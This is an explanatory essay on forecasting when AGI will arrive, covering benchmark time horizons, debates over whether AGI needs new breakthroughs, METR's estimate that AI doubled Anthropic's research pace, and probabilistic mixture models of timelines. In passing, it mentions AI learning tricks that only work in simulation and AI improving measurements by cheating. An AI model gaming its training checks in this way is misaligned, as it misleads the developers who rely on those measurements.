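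In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) thinks the best-known charts of AI progress have the same problem. He uses an estimate, based on scores from other benchmarks, that the best AI on 1 September could complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. He calculates that this is 133 times the figure in OpenAI's data on its own research work, which would put the real-world figure at about 12 minutes. Part of the gap comes from comparing different models, and matching them cuts the ratio to 33. Critics also told Naam that some of the real tasks might be impossible, and no AI can succeed 80% of the time if more than a fifth of the tasks can't be done.

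Even so, a 33-fold gap is too large to dismiss. It also makes Todd's forecast harder to score, because six hours looks far too low beside the benchmark estimate and 30 times too high beside OpenAI's data. He was forecasting METR's measure, so it is fair to score him on that. If METR's figure for December is near 26.7 hours, only two of the five outcomes he forecast will have fallen inside his intervals.

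### From next year's scores to AGI

Scores on short-range forecasts are most useful for exposing overconfidence. Someone whose intervals for next December are repeatedly too narrow is unlikely to do better for 2040. Many AGI forecasts also extend the same trends as short-range forecasts, so a forecaster who misjudged the trend in 2025 should check how much their AGI date depends on it.

Accurate short-range forecasts are limited evidence that a forecaster's long-range forecasts are right. The forecasters who were about right on the benchmarks of 2025 had a median forecast of 2030 for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task. Somebody who expected such AI in 2060 could have made the same forecasts for 2025. The two would disagree about how benchmark results lead to AGI, especially about whether anything is still missing, and one year of scores isn't enough to settle that.

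Equal steps on a chart of AI time horizons do not always represent equal amounts of progress, though a forecaster who extends a line through them assumes they do. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking them 30 minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

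Most benchmarks also leave out work that a computer can't mark. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), an update METR published in November, added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two kinds of task, and AI may soon improve at both. But a forecaster could have predicted every FrontierMath score correctly without learning how well AI does either.

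Sarma and colleagues point out that the field lacks resolved forecasts to check its calibration against. For AGI itself, the few results are also lopsided, because until AGI arrives, only forecasts that named too early a date can be proved wrong. Simon's deadline passed in 1985, so he was clearly wrong. Someone who predicted in 1965 that AGI would take 300 years may have been much further off, but nobody can check that forecast yet. The long list of failed early predictions is therefore weaker evidence for late dates than it seems.

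Another AGI forecast will soon be tested. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* was sceptical. If no such system exists by spring 2027, Anthropic's date will have been wrong, although the outer limit given by its CEO, Dario Amodei, is 2030 and will still be years away.

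## Does artificial general intelligence still need breakthroughs nobody has made?

In this debate, a breakthrough is a new idea or method that developers wouldn't get by adding computing power and data and making small refinements to their current methods. People who say AGI still needs one can mean three different things.

Some people who say artificial general intelligence needs breakthroughs mean that AI lacks abilities people have, such as learning on the job or picking up a skill from a few examples. Developers might add these by extending existing methods, without a new idea. Others think AI needs a different basic design, which they can already describe in outline. They could be right and still expect that design to work within a few years. Still others think nobody has had the necessary idea yet. This last claim causes forecasters the most trouble, because they can't estimate how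 long the remaining work will take if nobody can describe it.

Surveys tend to mix these claims up. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 people, mostly researchers, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. People could have given that answer whether they thought a few better algorithms would be enough or that the whole field was taking the wrong approach. The survey also came before AI's mathematical results of 2026, so it is now mainly of historical interest. Sarma and colleagues likewise use one label, "paradigm shift advocates", both for people who expect improved designs to deliver AGI in the 2030s and for those who don't expect it until the 2050s or later. They put Gary Marcus at the sceptical end of this group.

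### LeCun's alternative to language models

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, is the best-known advocate of a different design. After 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist, he left to start AMI, a company with a reported $1 billion in funding (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). AMI is building "world models", systems that learn how the physical world behaves and predict how actions will change it. LeCun considers large language models useful but doesn't think they will lead to real intelligence.

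LeCun's argument includes a calculation that the Chinese technology site IT之家 published in November in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which are roughly words. At three bytes each, that comes to 60 to 90 terabytes, nearly all the public text on the internet. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about two megabytes a second, so the child has taken in about 115 terabytes of visual data. LeCun rounds both totals to 100 terabytes and concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

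The calculation shows that children take in a lot of data by looking, but not that they need it. A child born blind receives none of those 115 terabytes and still grows up with human intelligence. LeCun could reply that blind children learn about the physical world through touch and hearing, but then his argument would depend on the kind of data rather than the amount. His conclusion also covers only text, and leading developers already train models on images and on problems that the models solve by trial and error.

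LeCun's better evidence is the skills that AI lacks. In Seoul in October he pointed out that a teenager learns to drive with a few hours' practice, while nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He accepted that language models do very well at programming and mathematics. The contrast is real, but most definitions of AGI concern cognitive work, little of which involves driving. An AI could also become an expert AI researcher without learning to drive, and then help to build the world models that LeCun wants.

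LeCun's view does not imply a late date either. In 2024, as Sarma and colleagues note, he said that human-level AI "will take several years if not a decade", though he added that it could take much longer.

### What a falling benchmark can't reveal

Toby Ord is less sure than LeCun about what is missing. In the July 2026 interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he observed that AI keeps going from poor to nearly perfect scores on benchmarks, but that nobody knows whether AGI requires mastering one more layer of ability or ten.

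Ord used the history of mathematics to explain this. Until the twentieth century, mathematicians spent about half their time on numerical calculation, which calculators then took over. From about 1980, software took over most of the routine algebra. Mathematics survived both changes because mathematicians had more important work to do. AI is now learning to prove theorems, but Ord argued that mathematicians also choose which questions deserve an answer and invent the concepts that make new questions possible. Before Claude Shannon founded information theory, for example, nobody could state a precise question about how much information a noisy channel can carry. Ord thought AI had not yet shown either ability, though he allowed that it might soon.

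He also thought that the recent leaps had mostly come in verifiable tasks, which a computer can mark. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. If each check takes one second, a single machine can do 100,000 checks in a little over a day. Ord contrasted this with an AI that had to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés before it learned to run a profitable one. At three months per café, one after another, that would take 25,000 years. Running them all at once would be faster but expensive. Simulated cafés would be cheap, but the AI might learn tricks that work only in the simulation.

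### Can a language model make Einstein's leap?

Ord says only that AI hasn't yet shown certain kinds of creativity. In *LLMs can't jump*, Tom Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that language models can't have one of them: abduction, which proposes a new explanation for something puzzling. He distinguishes it from induction, which infers a rule from many cases, and deduction, which applies a known rule to a case. He grants that AI has mastered induction and is quickly mastering deduction. But Einstein had too few observations to infer general relativity by induction, and he couldn't have deduced its axioms, because deduction starts from axioms. Zahavy concludes that Einstein needed abduction and that language models are "structurally incapable" of it.

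If Zahavy is right that language models can't make a leap like Einstein's, and if the next kind of AI requires one, current systems could refine their own design but couldn't invent their successor. Zahavy's history shows that general relativity took more than a lot of data, but it doesn't show that language models can't propose explanations. A coding agent does abduction on a small scale when it sees one strange error message and works out which hidden fault would produce it. Zahavy would need to show that Einstein's leap differs from this in kind, not just in size.

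In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a test in which a model would be trained only on what people knew in 1911, to see whether it could discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026) describes some early attempts of this kind. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on texts from before 1900 and told it about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, an idea close to the modern concept of photons, but it mostly imitated the language of old physics books without grasping how the phenomena were related.

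Nick Levine and colleagues trained another model on material from before 1930, but it sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly. Later material had probably got into the training data, since old documents can carry the wrong date. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues gave an AI model several simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model produced a different law for each system, and all of them were wrong.

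The two historical models are weak evidence about the leading systems, which are trained with far more computing power and text. A larger version of the test may have the same problem, because there may not be enough old text to train a frontier model. If the model failed, the cause might be too little text, while a success might come from later text leaking into the training data. Too little data is less likely to explain Mullainathan's result, since the researchers could simulate as many planets as they wanted. But that model was trained specifically on orbits, and a general system trained on scientific writing might do better.

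### What existing methods have already done

AI has often got past a barrier soon after people named it. In *A beginning for mathematics*, the mathematician Litt (2026) writes that AI couldn't reliably add two numbers three years earlier and was now settling major open questions without human help. He found it hard to imagine another year of such progress, but expected it anyway.

About two years ago the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei why language models, which know so much about many fields, had not made discoveries by connecting ideas across them. In May 2026 an AI disproved Paul Erdős's 80-year-old unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart. Ord said the proof linked two areas of mathematics that nobody had known were related. Mullainathan told *Nature* the proof was a real conceptual advance because the AI had introduced some small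 new abstractions, though he thought it had mostly combined ideas already in the literature. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

The ability that Patel had found missing therefore appeared within two years. It is less clear whether that took a breakthrough. Language models first learned by predicting text. Developers then added large amounts of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and Ord credits the resulting "reasoning models" with transforming mathematics and coding. People who said in 2023 that predicting text would never be enough can claim to have been right, but so can people who expected steady improvement, if they call the new training a refinement. Unless both sides say beforehand what will count as a breakthrough, either can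 claim that almost any result supports its view.

To estimate how much progress comes from ordinary work, Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They spent between tens of thousands of dollars and $100,000 on computing. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) reports that better data explained more of the improvement in models' initial training than better designs did. Most of the gain from data came from better filtering and AI-generated text, which researchers can work on without any new theory.

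That is good evidence that refinement can achieve a lot. But the study starts two years after researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The field was improving one big idea during that period, so we can't use the study to judge whether AGI needs another.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

AI might also supply the missing ideas itself. If it could, whether AGI needs a breakthrough would matter much less for when AGI arrives. The best public evidence on AI's contribution to AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

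Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR reached this estimate. From August to October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

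The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. That last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

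Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

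If AI is doubling the pace of progress, it must be speeding up the researchers by more than that, because models improve through greater computing power as well as the better algorithms researchers find. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much. If algorithms used to provide half of the progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). If they used to provide two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty in METR's estimate.

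Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so that the rate of discovery grows with the square root of each. With the same computing power for experiments, researchers would then need to do four to nine times as much work to make discoveries two to three times as fast. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which brings Cotra's estimate to about ten times as much work. She calls this very uncertain. For example, if labour had an exponent of three-quarters instead of a half, the range of four to nine would fall to about 2.5 to 4.3. Karthik Tadepalli also thinks Anthropic's staff would not believe in a tenfold speed-up if they considered what it implied.

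Even if Cotra is right, the speed-up doesn't show that AI is coming up with the important ideas. Anthropic could get the same speed-up if people chose every research direction and AI wrote the code and ran the experiments. If current methods are going to stop producing progress, Anthropic would reach that point sooner. But its researchers would also have more time to try unusual ideas, so AI could help them make a breakthrough sooner.

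METR's estimate also applies only to well-specified tasks. AP (2026) summarised it as Anthropic developing its AI "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", which readers could easily take to mean that the models were improving twice as fast at everything.

### Why Patel changed his mind

For a year and a half, Patel had argued that AI's inability to learn as people do was limiting its usefulness at work. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) said he now expected superintelligence by 2030 and that it could plausibly come in 2027.

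He still thinks AI lacks the missing abilities and is worse than people at almost everything, and he complains that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't be his video editor. But he changed his mind about whether AI needs those abilities to do AI research. He argues that AI is already superb at tasks with checkable results, and that AI research has many of them. He expects automated researchers to make as much progress in one year as the field made between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and to build systems with the flexible learning that today's models lack.

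The speed of change inside the companies helped sway him. Among the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who use AI most, spending on coding agents rose from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its research and development work, up from under 1% in February. These figures show that researchers are quickly handing work over to AI, but they don't measure how good the results are.

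In reply to Ord, Patel agrees that AI has shown little sign of asking powerful questions or founding new fields of mathematics, but says it solved a Millennium problem without those abilities. He thinks AI research needs them even less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand things, so a new concept can be worth more to them than a hundred proofs, while AI companies mostly want a method that works, whether or not anyone can explain why. Patel cites Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher who thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier, because other researchers had already identified its main ingredient, a technique called attention. If the field's biggest breakthrough was mostly a new combination of known parts, an AI that is good at combining ideas might find the next one.

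In 2015, researchers could have combined known techniques in a huge number of ways, and nothing indicated which combination would turn out to matter. AI's advantage would be that it can try many more combinations, provided that each attempt takes few resources.

Cindy Wu objected on X that most of the work in building AGI is turning vague goals into measurements that an AI can improve on without cheating. Patel replied that good measurements already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether it can derive relativity from old books. He added that methods built for one purpose often work for others. Researchers designed the transformer for translation, but it also generates images well.

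Patel is right that such tests exist, but some are more useful than others. Developers have been improving text prediction for years, and the resulting models still can't learn to edit his videos. The video game test is much closer to the ability he says is missing, but the score only shows whether an idea worked, and researchers still have to find the idea. The same is true of an open mathematical problem, but a computer can check each proposed proof with little computing power, whereas researchers may learn whether a new way of training AI works only from a run that takes weeks and uses a whole data centre.

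AI research therefore lies somewhere between proving theorems and running cafés. If small experiments reliably predict what happens in large training runs, AI can test thousands of new ideas, and Patel's comparison with mathematics works. If the most important ideas work only at full scale, the supply of computing power will limit how many anyone can test, however clever the AI is.

### From checkable tasks to judgement

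Newsroom America reports that, for *MIT Technology Review*, the central question about METR's latest measurements is how far progress on verifiable tasks carries over to work where success is harder to measure. The evidence so far suggests that it partly carries over.

METR's models failed to design a single useful test of AI, a task close to what Wu says AI research requires. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed these more creative tasks, wasn't surprised that the models fell short. Only a few such tasks exist, however, and they don't show how quickly models are improving at them.

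*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports a study in which 6,749 scientists rated research ideas that AI had generated from their own papers. The invitation went to the writers of 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. Models without reasoning training kept producing similar ideas, while reasoning models produced a wider range. No model spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis (that one thing has no effect on another), which human scientists do more freely. When AI models rated the ideas, their ratings agreed only weakly with the scientists' ratings.

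The study's results are less clear-cut than its pessimistic title. The scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own and cared more about whether an idea was likely to be true than whether it was new, so some may have given low ratings to the kind of original ideas the study was looking for. A fairly small model trained on the scientists' ratings also predicted those ratings up to 27% better than the most advanced models did, and was about as consistent with them as human peer reviewers are. Human ratings can therefore stand in for an automatic check, at least for judging which ideas experts will like. But they are slow and expensive to collect, and an AI that learned from them would also learn the experts' prejudices.

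Verifiability may also be an incomplete guide to what AI can and can't do. Greenblatt has written that AI agents do best on software tasks that are easy to check and don't need many new ideas. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* tested explanations of this kind by having GPT-5.4 grade METR's tasks on various properties, then checking which properties correlated with difficulty for AI. The pattern proved hard to describe with simple, measurable properties. However, METR's older tasks are poorly suited to testing whether ease of checking matters, because nearly all of them are scored automatically.

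Measurement is part of the difficulty, because slow progress on hard-to-check research can look much like poorly measured progress. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* notes that people can judge AI's progress on such research either from daily experience or from special tests, which often rely on imperfect AI judges. It also reports that the experiments a model proposes often need major changes.

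### What past surprises can prove

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, doubts that superintelligence is imminent, but thinks the forecasters who expected fast progress seem to have been more accurate so far about AI's capabilities. He knows of no decisive sceptical argument, and thinks the existing ones show at most that change will be slower and more uneven than enthusiasts expect.

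That record comes mostly from tasks that a computer can mark. Suppose AGI requires 20 abilities and computers can mark 12 of them. AI could master all 12, surprising forecasters each time, while the other eight remained almost untested. The surprises would still be some evidence about those eight, because skills do spread. Patel notes that developers first built reasoning models to solve school mathematics and simple coding problems, and the models then became useful in many other fields. But because the 12 are all abilities that computers can mark, success on them is weaker evidence about the other eight than success on 12 abilities picked at random would be.

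Sceptics also make a weak inference when they conclude from something AI can't do that it needs a new idea. Existing methods, or modest extensions of them, have often done it a year or two later. Anyone who says this now about learning on the job should explain why it differs from earlier cases such as arithmetic or connecting ideas across fields. One possible answer is that today's models mostly stop learning when training ends, whereas arithmetic never required them to keep learning. That claim is specific enough that developers could prove it wrong by building a system that improves at a job over several months.

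Ord's point about unknown layers has a different weakness. However many layers AI masters, someone can always suggest another, so no success could refute it. His argument is a good reason to be uncertain about when artificial general intelligence will arrive, which is how he uses it, but it would be a poor reason to be confident that it will arrive late.

### Observations that would separate the views

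Several of these disputes should become easier to judge over the next few years. The table lists results that would support one side or the other, though none would be conclusive alone.

| What to watch | Would suggest that present methods are enough | Would suggest that something is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar video games | With more training of the current kind, AI learns new games about as fast as people | AI still needs far more practice than people, while its other scores keep rising |
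| Learning on the job | A system gets steadily better at one job for months, as a new employee would | Each new version starts from the same level and needs retraining |
| METR's judgement tasks | Staff begin to find AI-designed tests useful | Models lead most AI research but still design no useful tests |
| Physical skills | Successors of language models learn them from modest amounts of data | World models learn them from far less data than anything built on language models |
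| Pace inside AI companies | Progress on open-ended work speeds up too | Only well-specified tasks speed up, or the acceleration fades |

The origin of new AI methods is also worth watching, but it is harder to interpret. If an AI devised a method no person had proposed, and it brought a large improvement, that would be strong evidence against Zahavy's claim about language models. LeCun could still be right that AGI needed a different design, and Patel could be right that it would come by 2030, because AI would have supplied the missing idea. To distinguish such an invention from ordinary refinement, outsiders would need to know who or what proposed each method, and companies have strong commercial reasons to keep that secret.

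Ord thinks that if scaling hasn't produced extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, that may be a sign that AGI needs new concepts. This evidence would be much stronger if companies had kept increasing their computing power until then, because a shortage of chips or money could also slow progress.

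## How can a forecast leave room for a breakthrough nobody can name?

The philosopher Karl Popper thought he had proved that nobody can predict the course of history. In his 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, quoted in Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?*, he argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow", we can't predict history either. He was attacking Marxism and other theories based on supposed laws of historical development. His argument also seems to rule out predicting when AGI will arrive if AGI needs an idea nobody has had yet, because anyone who could fully describe the idea would already have it.

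One reply, in Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*, is that Popper made his claim true by definition. If "future knowledge" means whatever nobody knows yet, then nobody knows it, but we can still predict some of what people will come to know. The article also mentions a more familiar reply, that some people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without understanding how to build it. Similarly, we can describe roughly what AGI would do without knowing how it would work.

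Forecasters can also estimate how often new ideas arrive without knowing what they will be, just as a fire service can estimate how many houses will burn next year without knowing which ones.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper distinguished scientific laws from trends, which can change or reverse when the conditions behind them change. Astronomers can predict eclipses because the solar system is isolated and its motions repeat, but human society is neither isolated nor repetitive. Past house fires help predict the rate of future ones because fires are common and the conditions that cause them change slowly. AI has had only a few major new ideas, and the money, researchers and computing power behind them have changed enormously. A forecaster can still estimate a rate of breakthroughs, but should treat it as a guess and allow for a wide range of other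 rates.

### A forecast in two parts

The previous section's dispute over whether AGI needs a breakthrough can go straight into a forecast as a probability. Let *p* be the chance that present methods suffice. The chance that AGI arrives within *t* years is then:

F(t) = p·A(t) + (1 − p)·B(t)

A(t) is the chance of arrival within *t* years if present methods suffice, and B(t) is the chance if they don't. A mixture forecast weights each distribution by how likely its condition is to hold, then adds them.

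A forecaster can get A from trends in computing power and benchmark scores. B needs a different approach, because there is no trend for an idea nobody has had. The simplest assumption is that AGI needs *k* breakthroughs, which arrive independently at an average rate of λ (lambda) a year. Then:

B(t) = 1 − Σ e^(−λt)(λt)^i / i!, adding up the terms from i = 0 to i = k − 1

Each term is the chance that exactly *i* breakthroughs have arrived by year *t*. The terms add up to the chance that fewer than *k* have arrived, and 1 minus that sum is the chance that researchers have all the breakthroughs they need.

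All the inputs in this example are invented. There is a 60% chance that present methods suffice, and if they do, AGI has a 70% chance of arriving within 5 years, 90% within 10 and 97% within 20. If they don't, AGI needs two breakthroughs, which arrive once every ten years on average (λ = 0.1 per year).

| Years from now | If present methods suffice (A) | If AGI needs two breakthroughs (B) | Mixture (F) |
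|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70% | 9% | 46% |
| 10 | 90% | 26% | 65% |
| 20 | 97% | 59% | 82% |

Researchers should expect one breakthrough in ten years, on average. The chance of none is 37%, and the chance of exactly one is also 37%, which leaves 26% for two or more. The mixture is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 26%, or about 65%.

The mixture passes 50% soon after the fifth year but doesn't reach 90% until 27 to 30 years from now, whereas A alone reaches 90% in ten years. The possibility that breakthroughs are missing therefore pushes back the late dates much more than the early ones.

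The formula for B assumes that AGI arrives as soon as researchers have the last idea, but developers would need time to build a system around it. A three-year delay would cut B's ten-year figure from 26% to 16%.

### Ten years without AGI

A forecaster can also use a mixture to work out how much to learn from waiting. Suppose ten years pass without AGI. The chance of this was only 10% if present methods sufficed, but 74% if AGI needed two breakthroughs. Multiplying by the starting weights gives 6% and 29%. The probability that present methods suffice has therefore fallen from 60% to about 6/35, or 17%.

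The chance of AGI in the following ten years is then 49%, down from 65% for the first ten. Someone who had used only A would still give it 70%, because they had considered no reason for the delay except bad luck.

This calculation assumes that developers kept adding computing power and data as quickly as A's forecast expected.

The rate of breakthroughs may also rise. For a rate that changes over time, the forecaster replaces λt in the formula with the total number of breakthroughs expected by year *t*. If AI doubled the rate at which researchers found new ideas, B would be 26% after 5 years, 59% after 10 and 91% after 20, and the mixture would be 53%, 78% and 95%. So a forecaster can believe that AGI needs new ideas without expecting it to arrive late. Kokotajlo, for example, accepts that today's AI learns inefficiently from data, but thinks this and other limitations will "melt away relatively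 quickly" once AI automates AI research.

### When the rate is a guess

Nobody knows λ, so a forecaster should use several values. In the table below, the second column keeps λ at 0.1 a year, and the third treats 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3 as equally likely. Both columns still assume that AGI needs two breakthroughs, and the numbers are again invented.

| Years from now | Rate known to be 0.1 | Rate uncertain |
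|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9% | 18% |
| 10 | 26% | 37% |
| 20 | 59% | 57% |
| 50 | 96% | 80% |

Uncertainty about how fast new ideas will come doubles the chance of AGI within five years, because they might come much faster than expected. It also raises the chance of a wait of more than fifty years from 4% to 20%. Being less certain here makes both early and late arrival more likely, rather than moving the whole forecast later.

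The number of missing breakthroughs matters at least as much. With λ back at 0.1, the chance of making them all within ten years is 63% if AGI needs one, 26% if it needs two and 2% if it needs four. A forecaster who can't choose between these numbers of breakthroughs can give each a weight and add up the weighted chances in the same way.

We can also learn about the rate by waiting. After ten years without AGI, the probability that the slowest of the three rates is right would rise from one in three to about one in two, and the probability for the fastest would fall to about one in ten. The hazard rate, which is the chance of success in the next year given failure so far, should therefore fall with each year of failure, unless something else has sped up research.

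### Learning from failure since 1956

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, worked out how fast it should fall. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and later learned only how much work had gone into AI and that AGI had not arrived. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as any human.

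Davidson started from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. For a project that has failed *n* times and never succeeded, the rule gives the next attempt a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. If each year counts as one attempt, the 64 failures up to 2020 give a chance of 1/66 for the next year and 20% by 2036.

But Laplace's rule treats success and failure as equally likely on the first attempt. By that reasoning, AI's founders had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within their first ten. The answer also depends on an arbitrary choice of time unit. Counting months instead of years raises the ten-year figure to 99%.

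Davidson therefore let the forecaster choose the first-trial probability, *f*, which measures how easy AGI seemed before anyone had tried. In his preferred version, the chance of success after *n* failures is:

1 / (1/f + n)

With f = 1/2, this is Laplace's rule again. The table shows how the choice of *f* affects the result.

| First-trial probability | Chance in the next year, after 64 failures | Chance by 2036 |
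|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.5% | 20% |
| 1/100 | 0.6% | 9% |
| 1/300 | 0.27% | 4% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.09% | 1% |

If someone expected AGI to be hard from the start, the failures should barely change their estimate. With f = 1/300, 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance only from 0.33% to 0.27%. Davidson concluded that the field's long record of failure doesn't justify giving AGI less than about a 5% chance by 2036. To go lower, a forecaster would have to assume that, as of 1956, AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

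Davidson favoured values between 1/1,000 and 1/100, though he considered all his arguments for this range fairly weak. One argument was based on how long other ambitious projects had taken. The 11 scientific and technological achievements he listed had a median completion time of 75 years. The result also depended on what counts as an attempt. Counting research labour instead of years raised the middle estimate for 2036 from 4% to 8%, and counting computing power raised it to 15%, because both were growing fast. His overall estimate was 8%, with plausible choices giving anything from 1% to 18%. It included a 10% initial weight on AGI being impossible. The mixture formula can include that possibility as a third part whose chance of success is always zero.

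These numbers are not useful as estimates for 2026, because Davidson deliberately left out all evidence about how capable AI had become, which is now the most important evidence. But his method is useful for B, because B becomes the same method when AGI needs one breakthrough and the forecaster is very unsure of the rate.

He also tried versions in which researchers had to complete several steps in order. These gave much lower chances than the simple version in the early decades, but later came within a factor of two of it, because by then researchers might already have completed all but one of the steps. A forecaster who is confident that AGI is still many breakthroughs away therefore needs evidence about what is missing.

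### Counting insights

The Median Group, a group of researchers, assumed that AI progresses by accumulating insights and asked what fraction of the necessary insights people already had, according to Epoch AI's review of AI forecasting models. To estimate the pace of new insights, they listed discoveries since 1945 that they judged at least as important as long short-term memory, an influential neural network design, and fitted a straight line to the running total.

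If a field makes discoveries at a steady rate, the fraction of the necessary insights it already has determines the forecast date. If it has half of them after 80 years, the rest will take another 80 years. If it has 80%, the rest will take 20 years, and if it has 95%, about four.

Nobody knows the fraction, so the model's users could enter their own beliefs about it or use a Pareto distribution, which has a very long tail. Under that distribution, every doubling of the number of insights has the same chance of not being enough. The model gave AGI a 15% chance of arriving by 2100, when the number of insights would be about twice what it was when Epoch AI wrote its review. If each doubling has an 85% chance of not being enough, it takes more than four doublings to bring the chance of failure below 50%. At a steady pace, four doublings take more than a thousand years, which is consistent with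 the model's median falling after the year 3000.

That date depends almost entirely on two assumptions. Discovery might slow because researchers find the easy insights first, or speed up because more people, and now AI systems, are looking. If the number of insights doubled every 20 years, four doublings would take 80 years. Epoch AI's staff gave this model only 3% of the weight when they combined five forecasting models.

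However, they interpreted the long tails of such models as futures in which AGI requires several unforeseen breakthroughs, which models based on trends in computing power tend to leave out.

### Widening a forecast for disagreement

Most forecasters start with a model or an opinion, then widen the forecast because other experts disagree or because the model may be wrong. They don't calculate B explicitly.

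In his Forethought essay, Ord argues against narrow forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive. Smart, well-informed people disagree about the timing, and they draw on evidence from different fields that no one person is well placed to judge. To hold a narrow forecast, someone has to think it very unlikely that any of these people sees the matter more clearly. Ord points out that when two people are equally well placed to judge a question, each should expect the other to see it better about half the time.

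Ord adds that the experts' forecasts cover a wider range of dates than their reputations suggest. In 2023 Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil each forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were very different, but the three distributions had similar shapes and overlapped a lot. Ord thinks a simple mixture of the three would be a reasonable forecast.

Different ways of combining forecasts can give very different answers. If one expert is sure of 2030 and another of 2050, averaging the dates gives 2040, a year both of them reject. Averaging the probabilities keeps both possibilities open. Adamczewski calls averaging probabilities a reasonable option for surveys but prefers the median forecast, mainly because the result is the same whether one takes the median of the probabilities or of the years.

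Another method is to average the odds geometrically, by multiplying them together and taking the root. Suppose one expert gives AGI an 80% chance by some date and another gives it 5%. The plain average is 42.5%, and the geometric method gives 31%. If the second expert lowers 5% to 1%, the plain average falls only to 40.5%, but the geometric result drops to 17%. The geometric method suits a group whose extreme answers come from real knowledge. It is risky if one member has forgotten to allow for breakthroughs or a sudden acceleration, because that person's overconfidence can pull the whole group's forecast down.

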